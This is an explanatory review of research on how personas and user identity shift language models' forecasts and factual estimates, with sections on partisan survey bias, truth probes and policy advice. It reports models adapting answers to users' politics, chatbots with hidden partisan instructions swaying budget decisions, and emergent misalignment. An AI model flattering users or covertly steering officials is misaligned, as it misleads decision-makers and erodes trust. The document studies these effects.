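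Kearney and colleagues scored consistency, not correctness, so their results also don't show whether anyone got worse answers. Some of their "facts" are disputed, such as whether school vouchers improve students' results. The questions about benefits have right answers, and both models classed women as eligible less often than men. But half of those questions describe someone who isn't eligible, so this shift could correct some answers and make others wrong.

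The conversations differed in more than the user's identity. Many were about values or controversial subjects, so a user's earlier remark about climate policy could have influenced the answer more than the user's age did.

*ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) studied which facts models present. The researchers asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics. Each prompt described the intended reader, who was one of 100 invented Americans. Software then compared the meaning of the responses. As a control, each model answered one question about genetically modified food 100 times for the same person.

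Responses varied more between users than in the control for 20 of the 25 models. When the researchers compared only the names mentioned in the responses, such as those of agencies and organisations, 14 models varied more between users, about as many as expected by chance. The control covered only one topic and one user, so some of the extra variation may come from the other topics.

Most of the changes that Banyas and colleagues describe are in tone and in which facts a model selects. When asked whether the US–Mexico border is secure, Qwen3-Max began with law enforcement for a group of users whose average age was 39, and with geography for a group whose average age was 21. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used simpler explanations and analogies for young users. Even if every statement in such answers is true, the choice of facts may leave readers with different impressions.

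The comparison would probably miss a changed number, because this kind of software treats "The trade deficit was $700 billion" and "The trade deficit was $900 billion" as having almost the same meaning. The trade deficit had the most consistent answers of the 15 topics, but users may still have gotten different figures. Banyas and colleagues also didn't check whether the facts were true.

Fu and colleagues also found changes in which facts the responses included. Their judges flagged 9 percent of default responses for leaving out one side's facts, compared with 20 percent when the prompt included the user's identity and 28 percent when it included the user's opinion instead. Such a response could mislead a policy adviser even if it contained no false statement.

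### Forecasts that favour one party

None of these studies collected forecasts. *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, an informal experiment by the economic forecaster Ghenis, collected them but varied the president instead of the user. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Grok predicted US outcomes for 2025 under Kamala Harris and under Donald Trump, with 500 runs per model and outcome.

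All three models predicted better results under Harris. GPT-4o's forecast of GDP per person was $388 (about 0.6 percent) higher, and Grok's was $802 (about 1.2 percent) higher. They also predicted that poverty would be lower under Harris, by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points respectively, which seems a lot for a president's first year.

With so many runs, the results are unlikely to be due to chance, but the prompt makes them hard to interpret. The model had to write a scene in which a senior Federal Reserve economist drafts an analysis of the year, so it may have predicted what such a person would write rather than what would happen to the economy. Claude and Gemini refused to make the predictions, so the results cover only the models that answered. Ghenis also knew of no study that had checked election-dependent forecasts like these against real outcomes.

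Even a better prompt wouldn't establish bias, because presidents pursue different policies and these can have different effects. The bias in the comparison is

(Harris forecast − Trump forecast) − (true expected result under Harris − true expected result under Trump).

The experiment measures only the gap between GPT-4o's forecasts for Harris and Trump, not the true difference between their policies' effects. If Harris's policies would have raised GDP per person by $388 more than Trump's, GPT-4o's gap would be correct, and a model that predicted no difference would be biased.

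Actual results can't settle the question either, because only one of the two candidates took office. If GPT-4o's forecast for 2025 under Trump turned out too low, its forecast under Harris might have been too low by the same amount, in which case the gap between them would still be correct.

A forecast that depends on who wins can also differ between candidates for reasons other than policy. Voters tend to reward the party in power when the economy is doing well. Harris was the sitting vice president, so a victory for her would have been a sign of a stronger economy, even if neither candidate's policies had any effect.

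Researchers could better test for partisan bias by describing each candidate's policies without names, then swapping the party labels. If the forecast changed with the label, that would be much better evidence of bias. They could also ask for a forecast of growth under Trump on behalf of a Democratic user and then a Republican one. The president and policies would be the same in both cases, so they couldn't justify different numbers.

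### Audiences, hopes and good news

A smaller informal test did vary the audience. GPT-4o was asked for the probability that AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, will be solved before 2040. The prompt described the audience as either a researcher or a policymaker, and half of the versions added that the model was trying to reassure them. Each of the four versions was run eight times.

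The request for reassurance raised the estimate by nearly 30 percent for both audiences (it is unclear whether this means percentage points). Whether the audience was a researcher or a policymaker made little difference. The test covers one model and one question whose answer nobody knows yet, so it is weak evidence about forecasts in general. "Reassure" is also close to an instruction to give a more hopeful answer. The result shows that a forecast's stated purpose can change it, which is separate from the effect of the user's identity.

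Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, also found that the person in the prompt hardly mattered. They gave 16 models 60 everyday scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately for the chances of success and failure. Their measure of optimism, in percentage points, is

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

Fourteen models had a positive skew, between 4.2 and 16.6 points. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a negative one. When the scenario stated the true probability, every model repeated it and the skew disappeared.

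The formula for this measure simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100. A positive score means only that the two probabilities add up to more than 100, so the measure doesn't detect optimism, despite its name. A model has a skew of 15 whether it gives success 70 percent and failure 45 percent or the reverse. Claude Haiku 4.5 counts as optimistic even though it gave failure a higher average probability (56 percent) than success (50 percent).

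A better explanation is that most of the models overestimate whichever outcome the question names. In political forecasts too, a model may estimate a higher chance of recession when a user asks about a recession than when another asks about continued growth, even with no information about either user's party.

Cho and Koshiyama tested for sycophancy by changing the person in the scenario from "a person" to "you" or to a close friend asking for advice. Estimates moved by less than 2 points in the two models they tested. But these changes affect whom the scenario is about, and "you" in a prompt normally means the model. None of the versions includes the user's politics or the outcome the user hopes for, so the result can't rule out sycophancy towards a partisan user.

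The content of the scenario mattered far more. Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence of either good or bad news, for example that a startup's founder had ten years of experience in the industry or had never run a startup before. Forecasts for the two versions differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. Such details are evidence, so they should affect a forecast. But a hopeful user may mention only the good news, and the model will then give a more hopeful forecast even if it ignores the user's identity.

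## Whether a shifted answer is a belief

A Republican who tells a survey that unemployment rose under a Democratic president may believe it, or may just be criticising the president, which is called expressive responding. Similarly, a model that gives a higher unemployment figure when assigned a Republican persona may have changed its estimate, or may only be writing what a Republican would say. To test which is happening, researchers have paid people for accurate answers and examined models' internal activity.

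### Paying people to be accurate

In an ordinary survey, a false answer that flatters one's party costs nothing. Suppose a Republican is 80 percent sure that unemployment fell, but would get 50 cents' worth of satisfaction from saying that it rose. Without payment, he says it rose. If a correct answer earns a dollar, saying "fell" is worth 80 cents on average, while saying "rose" is worth 20 cents plus the 50 cents of satisfaction, so he now gives his real view. In general, someone who is sure of the uncomfortable answer with probability p will give it if

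payment × (2p − 1) > satisfaction from the partisan answer.

A Republican who really thinks unemployment rose will say so whether or not they are offered a dollar for a correct answer. So if payment shrinks the gap between the parties' answers, some of that gap probably came from people giving answers they didn't believe.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, ran this test in 2004 and 2008, when George W. Bush was president. Americans estimated facts such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of petrol, and a randomly chosen group earned $1 or $2 for each correct answer. An error was congenial if it flattered the respondent's party, as when a Republican underestimated unemployment. Bias was the percentage of congenial errors minus the percentage of uncongenial ones.

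Without payment, 39.6 percent of partisans' answers were congenial errors and 28.1 percent were uncongenial errors, a bias of 11.5 points. With payment, the bias fell by nearly half, to 6.1 points. But the 5.4-point drop has a standard error of 2.6, so the true effect could be close to zero or close to the whole bias.

In 2008, another group got a message instead of money, saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and asking for accuracy. The bias was 9.9 points in that year's control group, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the message. If payment worked only because insincere answers lost people money, an unpaid request shouldn't have reduced the bias as much. Many people may have been treating the questions as matters of opinion until someone told them otherwise.

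In the control group, people who knew more about politics were also more biased, and the payment and the message removed that pattern. This suggests that the politically knowledgeable people in Farhart and Struby's study, who showed the largest partisan gap in inflation estimates, may have been better at picking the answer that suited their party, rather than more mistaken about inflation.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found a somewhat larger effect. According to Prior and colleagues, payment cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans by slightly more than half. That figure leaves out questions on which unpaid Democrats and Republicans didn't differ. This probably exaggerates the reduction a little, because some of the gaps on the questions that were kept will have been wide by chance and would look smaller in a second group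 even without payment.

Bullock and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people could earn money by answering "don't know", and the bias fell further. Some partisans evidently realise that they don't know the answer, and guess in their party's favour when they have to answer.

### Two conflicting results from 2025

Paying people for correct forecasts has an advantage over paying them for correct facts, because nobody can look up the answer. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes such an experiment by the political scientist Matthew Graham. In April and May 2025, more than 2,800 Americans predicted GDP growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet published. Some could earn $2 for a correct prediction.

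Without the bonus, Republicans' predictions were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats'. With it, the gap was 0.38, a reduction that was not statistically significant. When Graham counted only whether people expected conditions to improve, worsen or stay the same, the gap was the same with and without the bonus. People offered the bonus did try harder, taking longer and being more likely to look up information, but their forecasts were still partisan. Graham concludes that the gap was mostly genuine, and says that about 40 percent of earlier published estimates also showed no effect.

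Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, found nearly the opposite for inflation alone. They surveyed about 1,000 people in September 2024 and about 1,000 in March 2025, roughly half of them the same people. They promised some participants a fixed $4 a year later, and others up to $10, depending on how close their forecast came to actual inflation. Paying for accuracy reduced the Wasserstein distance between the two parties' forecasts by 75 percent before the election and 66 percent after it.

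The table shows the forecasts from March 2025, in percent:

| | Democrats, mean | Republicans, mean | Democrats, median | Republicans, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | 14.9 | −1.6 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Reward for accuracy | 6.3 | −0.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The gap between the means fell by 58 percent, but the gap between the medians fell by only 38 percent, from 3.2 points to 2.0, so much of the effect came from people with extreme forecasts. This may explain part of the conflict with Graham, since extreme answers carry no extra weight when a researcher counts only whether people expect things to get better or worse. The larger reward and the focus on inflation could also contribute to the conflict.

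Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the partisan gap to "cheap talk", meaning answers that people don't believe but can give without penalty. Their results for independents suggest that the reward made some people more careful as well as more honest. Before the election, it lowered independents' average forecast from 8.4 to 3.4 percent, although independents have no party to defend.

People can also give partisan answers out of carelessness. Prior and colleagues describe a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate and infers that it must be high because a Republican is in the White House. She isn't lying, but with more motivation she might notice that this is a poor way to estimate it. A payment experiment can't distinguish her from someone who knew the right figure and hid it, because payment changes both people's answers.

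A partisan gap that remains when people are paid for correct answers doesn't prove that they believe their answers either. The Republican in the example above would still say that unemployment rose if saying it gave him 70 cents' worth of satisfaction. Other people may want to correct for their politics but not know enough to do so. Payment experiments show that the partisan gaps in ordinary surveys are roughly an upper limit on the real differences in belief. A persona that reproduces those gaps exactly may therefore be reproducing some answers that the people themselves didn't believe.

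### Roles and selected personas

Money can't motivate a language model, and an appeal for accuracy is ambiguous. A model playing a Republican might respond to it by dropping the role, or by playing a Republican who is trying hard to be accurate.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) draws on two accounts of what a model does when it takes on an identity. One is from Shanahan and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that people should understand a chatbot's behaviour as role-play rather than attribute human mental states to it. On this view, when a Republican persona puts unemployment at 9 percent, the figure is evidence about the character, but it is no better evidence of the model's own estimate than an actor's line is of the actor's opinions.

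Marks and colleagues proposed the "persona selection model" in 2026. Working out what kind of person is writing a text helps predict how it continues. A language model trained to make these predictions therefore learns to take on the writer's character, and in each conversation it adopts whichever persona best fits the context. The instruction "You are a conservative Republican" is strong evidence about which persona fits.

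The accounts are compatible, but persona selection complicates the search for the model's "own" view. If a model always answers as some persona, its default helpful assistant is also a persona. Removing the Republican persona then gives the assistant's estimate rather than one free of any persona.

Under either account, the role might change how the model represents the facts, or only the answers it gives. An actor who plays Aristotle can say that the Sun orbits the Earth without forgetting any astronomy. Whether the same is true of a model is an empirical question.

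### Truth probes

As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers converts every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers. A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the model represents a statement as true. It gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

The x's are the model's internal numbers at the end of the statement, and the weights w and the constant b come from training the probe. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements. They then rescaled the scores so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true statement gets 1:

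calibrated score = (score − average for false) / (average for true − average for false).

If a statement's score rises by 0.05, it has moved a twentieth of the way from a typical falsehood to a typical truth.

The experiment tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B with 15 historical personas: ten real people, such as Charles Darwin, and five general types from particular eras. For each persona, the researchers had Claude write 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether, but would presumably have rejected the claim that sound travels faster than light.

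The pairing matters because a persona prompt might raise or lower the scores of all false statements, perhaps by making the text unusual. Both kinds of statement are false and concern the same topics, so subtracting the change in one kind's scores from the change in the other's cancels this general effect. The remaining difference should come from the character's views.

### Prompted and trained personas

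A prompt that described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge was enough to make Llama answer every question about its name, birthplace and occupation in character. The probe found little change in what the model represented as true. The prompt lowered the probe's scores for falsehoods, and for all 15 personas the drop was smaller for falsehoods the character believed than for those the character rejected. But the probe still didn't group the character's false beliefs with true statements. There was also no significant evidence that the prompt made the model represent modern discoveries as less true.

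Sturgeon and colleagues also trained personas into the models in two ways. The first was simple fine-tuning on 300 question-and-answer pairs written in character. The second, Open Character Training, is a longer procedure that starts from a short document describing the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit the document over its own ordinary answers, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself.

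To test how firmly a model held to a false belief, the researchers inserted the claim into the conversation as if the model had just made it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama:

| Training | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim | Shift in truth probe |
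|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fine-tuning | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

The last row is a comparison with models trained differently, which show emergent misalignment: training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes them behave badly in general. The falsehoods in that row are also different, and the probe shift is for the most affected ones, such as denials of historical atrocities.

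After simple fine-tuning, the model usually withdrew the character's false belief when challenged, often while staying in character. When challenged on true statements that the character would have accepted, it defended them 65 percent of the time, so it wasn't simply giving in to any pressure. When the persona came from a prompt alone, the model defended the false beliefs even less often.

Open Character Training changed much more. It also made Llama 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern facts that the character would not have accepted. The contrast was smaller on Qwen, which defended 42 percent of false beliefs after Open Character Training and 17 percent after simple fine-tuning.

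The probe shift of 0.12 is weaker evidence than the behaviour. Elsewhere, the paper reports the same figure for layer 30 of Llama, where a probe trained on plain text does no better than chance on statements in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe ranks a true statement above a false one 92 percent of the time, the gap between believed and rejected falsehoods is 0.20 after Open Character Training and −0.03 after simple fine-tuning. This more reliable measurement supports the same conclusion more strongly.

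### Whether the original estimate is still there

These results suggest an argument that persona prompts are less worrying than they look:

1. When a model answers in a prompted persona, it predicts what the character would say.
2. The prompt leaves the model's own estimate intact.
3. A question asked outside the role brings out that estimate.

If all of this is true, a prompted persona changes the model's answer but not its belief, and anyone can recover the original estimate by asking again.

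The default forecast can be recovered in a new conversation because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. If the forecast for higher unemployment is 58 percent by default and 50 percent with a Republican persona, a new conversation without the persona will give about 58 again, regardless of the probe results. The probes provide evidence about what happens during the role. That matters to someone who asks the model to step out of character in the same conversation, where its earlier answer is still part of the text. A reply of 58 would suggest that the role left the estimate unchanged, while 53 would suggest that the earlier answer was still influencing the model.

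Training a persona into a model changes the model's weights, so deleting the character's name from the prompt may not bring back the old answers. The safe way to recover them is to query the original model, if the developer still has it.

An answer given as a forecaster is also less clearly just a prediction about the character than an answer given as Darwin, because a model told to forecast *as* a Republican can interpret the prompt as a request for a real forecast.

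The difficulty is more serious for forecasts. The probes were trained on statements that are clearly true or false, and Llama's training data leave no doubt that the aether doesn't exist. Nothing comparable settles whether unemployment will be higher in twelve months. The model may have no estimate until someone asks for one, and then put one together on the spot, as survey respondents often do. If Stevanović's two economists arrived at their forecasts by comparing 2021 with different periods, there was no separate forecast hidden behind the role. Asking again without the persona would produce a new forecast rather than reveal an earlier one.

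Researchers could test this with a different probe, trained to predict a model's default probabilities for thousands of forecasting questions from its internal activity as it reads each one. Suppose the model's default forecast for a question is 58 percent, but it answers 50 percent when given a persona. If the probe still predicted 58 percent with the persona in place, the default forecast would still be present in the model's internal activity. If the probe predicted 50 percent, the result would be harder to interpret, because the probe might only be picking up the answer the model was about to give.

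Factual estimates would be easier to study with the existing method. Chuang and colleagues' Republican and Democratic agents estimated the US unemployment rate in December 2016. A truth probe could score two statements under each party's persona, one giving the correct rate and the other giving 9 percent. If the correct rate scored as truer under both personas but the model still answered 9 percent under one of them, that answer would be the model's version of expressive responding.

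Even on settled facts, a truth probe may track how plausible a statement sounds or how often people write it, rather than belief, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. Their figures give some reason to suspect this. After simple fine-tuning, the falsehoods that the characters believed averaged 0.43 on Llama, but the training had raised them by only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, far above the 0 of a typical falsehood. A probe that responds to familiar or plausible claims would give this result, since old books contain many confident statements about the aether. Such a probe might also miss a real change in belief.

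One good reply is that the probe registered a large shift in the models with emergent misalignment, so it can detect change. Another is that its scores predicted behaviour. Models defended about 7 percent of statements whose score was one standard deviation below average, and 27 percent of those one standard deviation above. But the correlation is only 0.21, so the score accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in which statements the models defended.

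The challenge test doesn't depend on the probe, and it also suggests that beliefs from prompted personas are weakly held. But the test is imperfect because "many experts disagree" is a reason to reconsider, and a sincere but modest believer might also back down. The fine-tuned models failed to defend even true statements about a third of the time.

A shifted answer misleads someone who reads only the output, whether or not the model believes it. If the best estimate is 58 percent and the model answers 50 under a persona, the reader is 8 points off either way. The Brier score is also the same, because it is calculated from the stated forecast and the outcome. Similarly, a poll misleads newspaper readers just as much if its respondents chose their answers to support their party as it would if they believed them. The difference between a role and a belief matters to people who can ask the question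 again, but users who can't see the system prompt may not know that the model was given a persona.

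## AI advisors in policy

Government officials are among the users who may not see the system prompt. Concern about AI advice in policy rests on three premises:

1. AI systems that advise officials answer under an assigned persona, or adapt to a guess about who the user is.
2. These identities shift the systems' forecasts and factual estimates.
3. Officials act on those forecasts and estimates.

If all three are true, assigned identities change government decisions, probably without anyone noticing. An official who reads of a 26 percent risk of recession can't tell that the same model would have estimated 34 percent under another identity.

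Researchers have only partly established that identities shift models' estimates. Giving a model an economist persona changed its forecasts when the persona's biography included a view of inflation, but hardly changed them otherwise. Political cues clearly change models' answers to opinion questions, but nobody seems to have measured how much a user's political party changes a model's forecasts.

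### Which identities reach officials

US agencies often get language models through resellers and other intermediaries rather than directly from developers, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo on how agencies should buy these models. The intermediaries may add their own system prompts or further training.

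In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic sets out standards of political even-handedness for its own platforms, but notes in a footnote that customers who build products on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values. An agency that buys such a product could therefore end up with a persona that none of its staff wrote. There seems to be no public example of a government system with a partisan persona, and a professional one, such as "senior economist", is much more likely.

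Officials also reveal things about themselves when they mention their department or the minister they are briefing, or use one party's vocabulary. A political identity is therefore more likely to affect official advice through the model adapting to the user, because nobody has to intend it.

### Whether officials use these forecasts

Most published examples are research. The Bank of England paper on inflation attitudes and Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated interest-rate committee show that economists are exploring such methods. Neither shows that any central bank bases policy on a language model's forecast.

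The closest documented case in intelligence work predates language models. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, held a competition for systems that combine human and machine forecasts. One of them, SAGE, used conventional statistical methods for its machine forecasts. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that SAGE did better than its human-only baseline.

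Informal use is harder to trace because an official who asks a chatbot about the risk of recession while drafting a memo leaves no public record. It's plausible that officials act on such forecasts, but the evidence on how AI advice affects decisions comes from experiments with members of the public.

### Partisan chatbots and a city budget

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct experiment. In it, 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans acted as a city's mayor and divided leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each participant submitted a first allocation to a chatbot, discussed its feedback with it and then made a final decision. The chatbot was GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative, or with no such instructions.

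Participants shifted money in the direction of the chatbot's bias, even when it was opposed to their own party. These were the average changes between the first and final allocations, in percentage points:

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

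Some of these changes might have happened with a neutral chatbot too. In 12 of the 16 combinations of party, chatbot and budget item, the difference from the neutral group was statistically significant.

In a second task, participants gave their opinions on obscure topics, such as a law on wildlife trade, before and after discussing them with the same chatbot. Five of eight comparisons with the neutral chatbot were statistically significant. Participants who recognised the chatbot's bias changed their opinions about as much as those who didn't, although this comparison wasn't randomised.

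How to divide a budget depends on values, so Fisher and colleagues couldn't score anyone's accuracy. They also told the chatbot which side to take on each topic, a much stronger intervention than only naming a party. The experiment shows that a slanted advisor can change a decision, but it doesn't show that a slightly different forecast from a persona would do the same.

### Persuasion with and without instructions

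Whether the chatbot is instructed to take a side makes a great difference. An early version of *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (Aldahoul et al., 2025) compared 31 models. It reported that voters who discussed an issue with a chatbot became up to 5 percentage points more likely to share its position, even when they were only looking for information.

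The current version of *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reaches a different conclusion. It now covers 43 models and reports a new experiment with 1,523 Americans. Each participant considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, in most cases after discussing the proposal with a model for three minutes. The researchers had already measured which models leaned left or right on each topic. They told some models to argue for their side and others only to stay on topic.

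Across these conversations, people moved an average of 3.5 points towards the model's position. But models without instructions to argue had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and the instructions added 10.6 points. In a short conversation, a single paragraph in the system prompt therefore influenced people much more than the model's ordinary political lean did. This makes a hidden persona more worrying than a default lean, at least if the persona leads the model to argue for a side.

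Models without instructions can still influence people. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models. Most participants discussed policy proposals, while a control group discussed travel. About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

Hewitt and colleagues compared these changes with the results of deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the issue in small groups. Across 65 proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction after conversations with models as after deliberation, so a model's influence isn't necessarily harmful. But unlike deliberation, the conversations with models did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

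Both studies measured opinions, and there are no comparable experiments on policy forecasts. People might also accept a model's estimate of recession risk more readily than its view on gun control, because the estimate looks like technical information.

### A poor assistant that improved forecasts

In one experiment that did measure forecasts, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to predict six quantities about five weeks ahead, including a US share index, the number of commercial flights worldwide and the computing power of the Bitcoin network. One group had a GPT-4 Turbo assistant with advice from superforecasters in its prompt. A second group had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

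When asked directly, the deliberately poor assistant gave forecasts that were 13 to 471 percent too high on all six questions. Yet the people who used it made errors 28 percent smaller than the control group's. The good assistant reduced errors by 24 percent, which was not significantly different. Without the Bitcoin question, which had an outsized effect on the results, the poor assistant reduced errors by 29 percent and the good one by 41 percent.

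This is probably because many participants did not know the right order of magnitude. Few people know how many commercial flights there are in a day, so even a figure 46 percent too high can help. Before the researchers trimmed extreme answers, average errors on some questions differed between groups by a factor of up to a thousand.

A government economist who already puts the risk of recession between 25 and 35 percent has much less to gain from a rough figure, and a persona's forecast that is 4 points off could easily make the economist's estimate worse. The trial is good evidence that flawed advice can be better than none for people who know little about a question, but it doesn't show that partisan advice is harmless to experts.

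### What a warning does

Warning users that an AI advisor is biased makes them more resistant to its advice, even when the advice is good. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits shrink a nation's wealth. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources, and saw a photo of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

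Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without the warning and by 0.86 points with it, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent. The warning also lowered the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34 to 22 percent. People who got the warning wrote more and argued more, so they weren't just losing interest.

ChatGPT was defending the economists' consensus in these conversations, so the warning mostly kept people from better information. A general notice that "this system may be politically biased" could have the same effect on officials. They would also need to know how much, and in which direction, the assigned identity has shifted the particular forecast they are using.

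### A small shift that flips a decision

Suppose an agency can support the economy at a cost of $3 billion, which prevents $10 billion of damage if a recession comes. With a recession risk of p, the expected net benefit in billions is 10p − 3, so the agency provides support only when the risk exceeds 30 percent. A language model's estimate of the risk is 26 percent under one persona and 34 percent under another, so the agency would provide support only if it used the second estimate.

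If the true risk is 30 percent, each persona's forecast is off by 4 percentage points, which worsens its expected Brier score by 0.04² = 0.0016. This is about a sixth of the improvement that Yuan and colleagues got by averaging ten runs. The personas are practically the same by the usual measure of accuracy, but the agency acts on one forecast and not on the other.

The decision can flip even if the official gives the model little weight. If the official's own estimate is 31 percent and the model's forecast counts for a quarter of the final judgement, the results are

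0.75 × 31 + 0.25 × 26 = 29.75 and 0.75 × 31 + 0.25 × 34 = 31.75.

The expected loss from the changed decision is limited. At a true risk of exactly 30 percent, acting and not acting have the same expected cost, so neither decision is a mistake. If the true risk is 34 percent, an agency that follows the lower forecast and doesn't act faces $3.4 billion in expected damage, which is $0.4 billion more than the $3 billion cost of acting. A forecast leads to the wrong decision only when the threshold lies between the forecast and the true risk, so the expected loss is never more than the forecast's error times the damage at stake, or $0.8 billion for an 8-point error.

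The larger problem is that whoever chooses the persona effectively chooses the decision when a case is close to the threshold. A contractor could do this using only forecasts that look reasonable, and later accuracy checks would be unlikely to expose it.

### Two identities whose average isn't neutral

An agency that tries to remove political bias by averaging forecasts made under each party's identity may shift the forecast toward one party. Suppose the default forecast is 40 percent, and it becomes 24 percent with one party's cue and 42 percent with the other's. The average is 33 percent, 7 points below the default, because one cue moved the forecast by 16 points and the other by only 2. Uneven effects like this are realistic, since Törnberg and Schimmel found that a conservative cue changed answers to opinion questions far more than a progressive one did.

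An agency with a threshold of 35 percent would act on the default forecast of 40 percent but not on the average of 33 percent. Treating the parties equally therefore changes the decision, and there is no general reason to think the change is an improvement. Averaging worsens the expected Brier score by 0.07² = 0.0049 if the true chance is 40 percent, and improves it by the same amount if the true chance is 33 percent.

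An agency has to record the default forecast as well as the 18-point gap between personas to know whether the personas' average differs from the default. Forecasts of 31 and 49 percent would also produce an 18-point gap, but their average is 40 percent, the same as the default.

### US rules on neutrality

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires the models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan, and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

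The Office of Management and Budget turned these principles into procurement rules in December 2025. New contracts for language models must include them, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where feasible. A vendor that refuses to correct violations can lose its contract. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their policies. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

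The neutrality principle applies differently depending on where the identity comes from. It allows an official to ask for a Republican economist's view, because the user has then prompted the partisan judgement. A contractor who hides a partisan persona in the system prompt appears to violate it. A model that adjusts its forecast after guessing the official's politics is harder to classify, since no developer intended the result and the official didn't ask for it. The truth-seeking principle might still cover this case, but someone would first have to discover the shift.

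Agencies are unlikely to detect a hidden persona from the documents they must request, which include the vendor's acceptable use policy, summary information about the model, user guides and a way to report violations. They may also request system prompts, changes made by intermediaries and the results of bias tests, which would be much more useful, but they don't have to. Reports from users won't help much either, because a user who sees a single forecast has nothing to compare it with.

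The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) goes further by requiring vendors to provide documentation that supports independent testing, including comparisons of paired prompts and checks for changes in a model's behaviour over time. For now it excludes management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the department's national laboratories.

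The department's strictest reviews apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, safety or critical infrastructure. An economic forecast that is one of several inputs to a decision would probably not qualify. Both documents also exempt national security systems, although they encourage agencies to apply the principles there where practicable. Much of the intelligence work that relies on forecasts is therefore outside the binding rules.

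### The laboratories' own tests

AI companies test for political bias, but their published tests don't cover forecasts. Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives, such as an essay in favour of each party's healthcare policy. The tasks Anthropic describes include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence, but not probability estimates.

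Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, mainly on whether each model had engaged equally well with both prompts. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic later reported 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

A model can score high on this test even if its forecasts shift a lot depending on which party the user supports. For example, it would count as even-handed if it told one party's supporter that the risk of a recession was 26 percent and the other's that it was 34 percent, as long as both explanations were equally detailed and well supported.

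OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative wording. A model grades each answer for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

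GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of earlier models. Strongly worded liberal prompts had the largest effect on objectivity.

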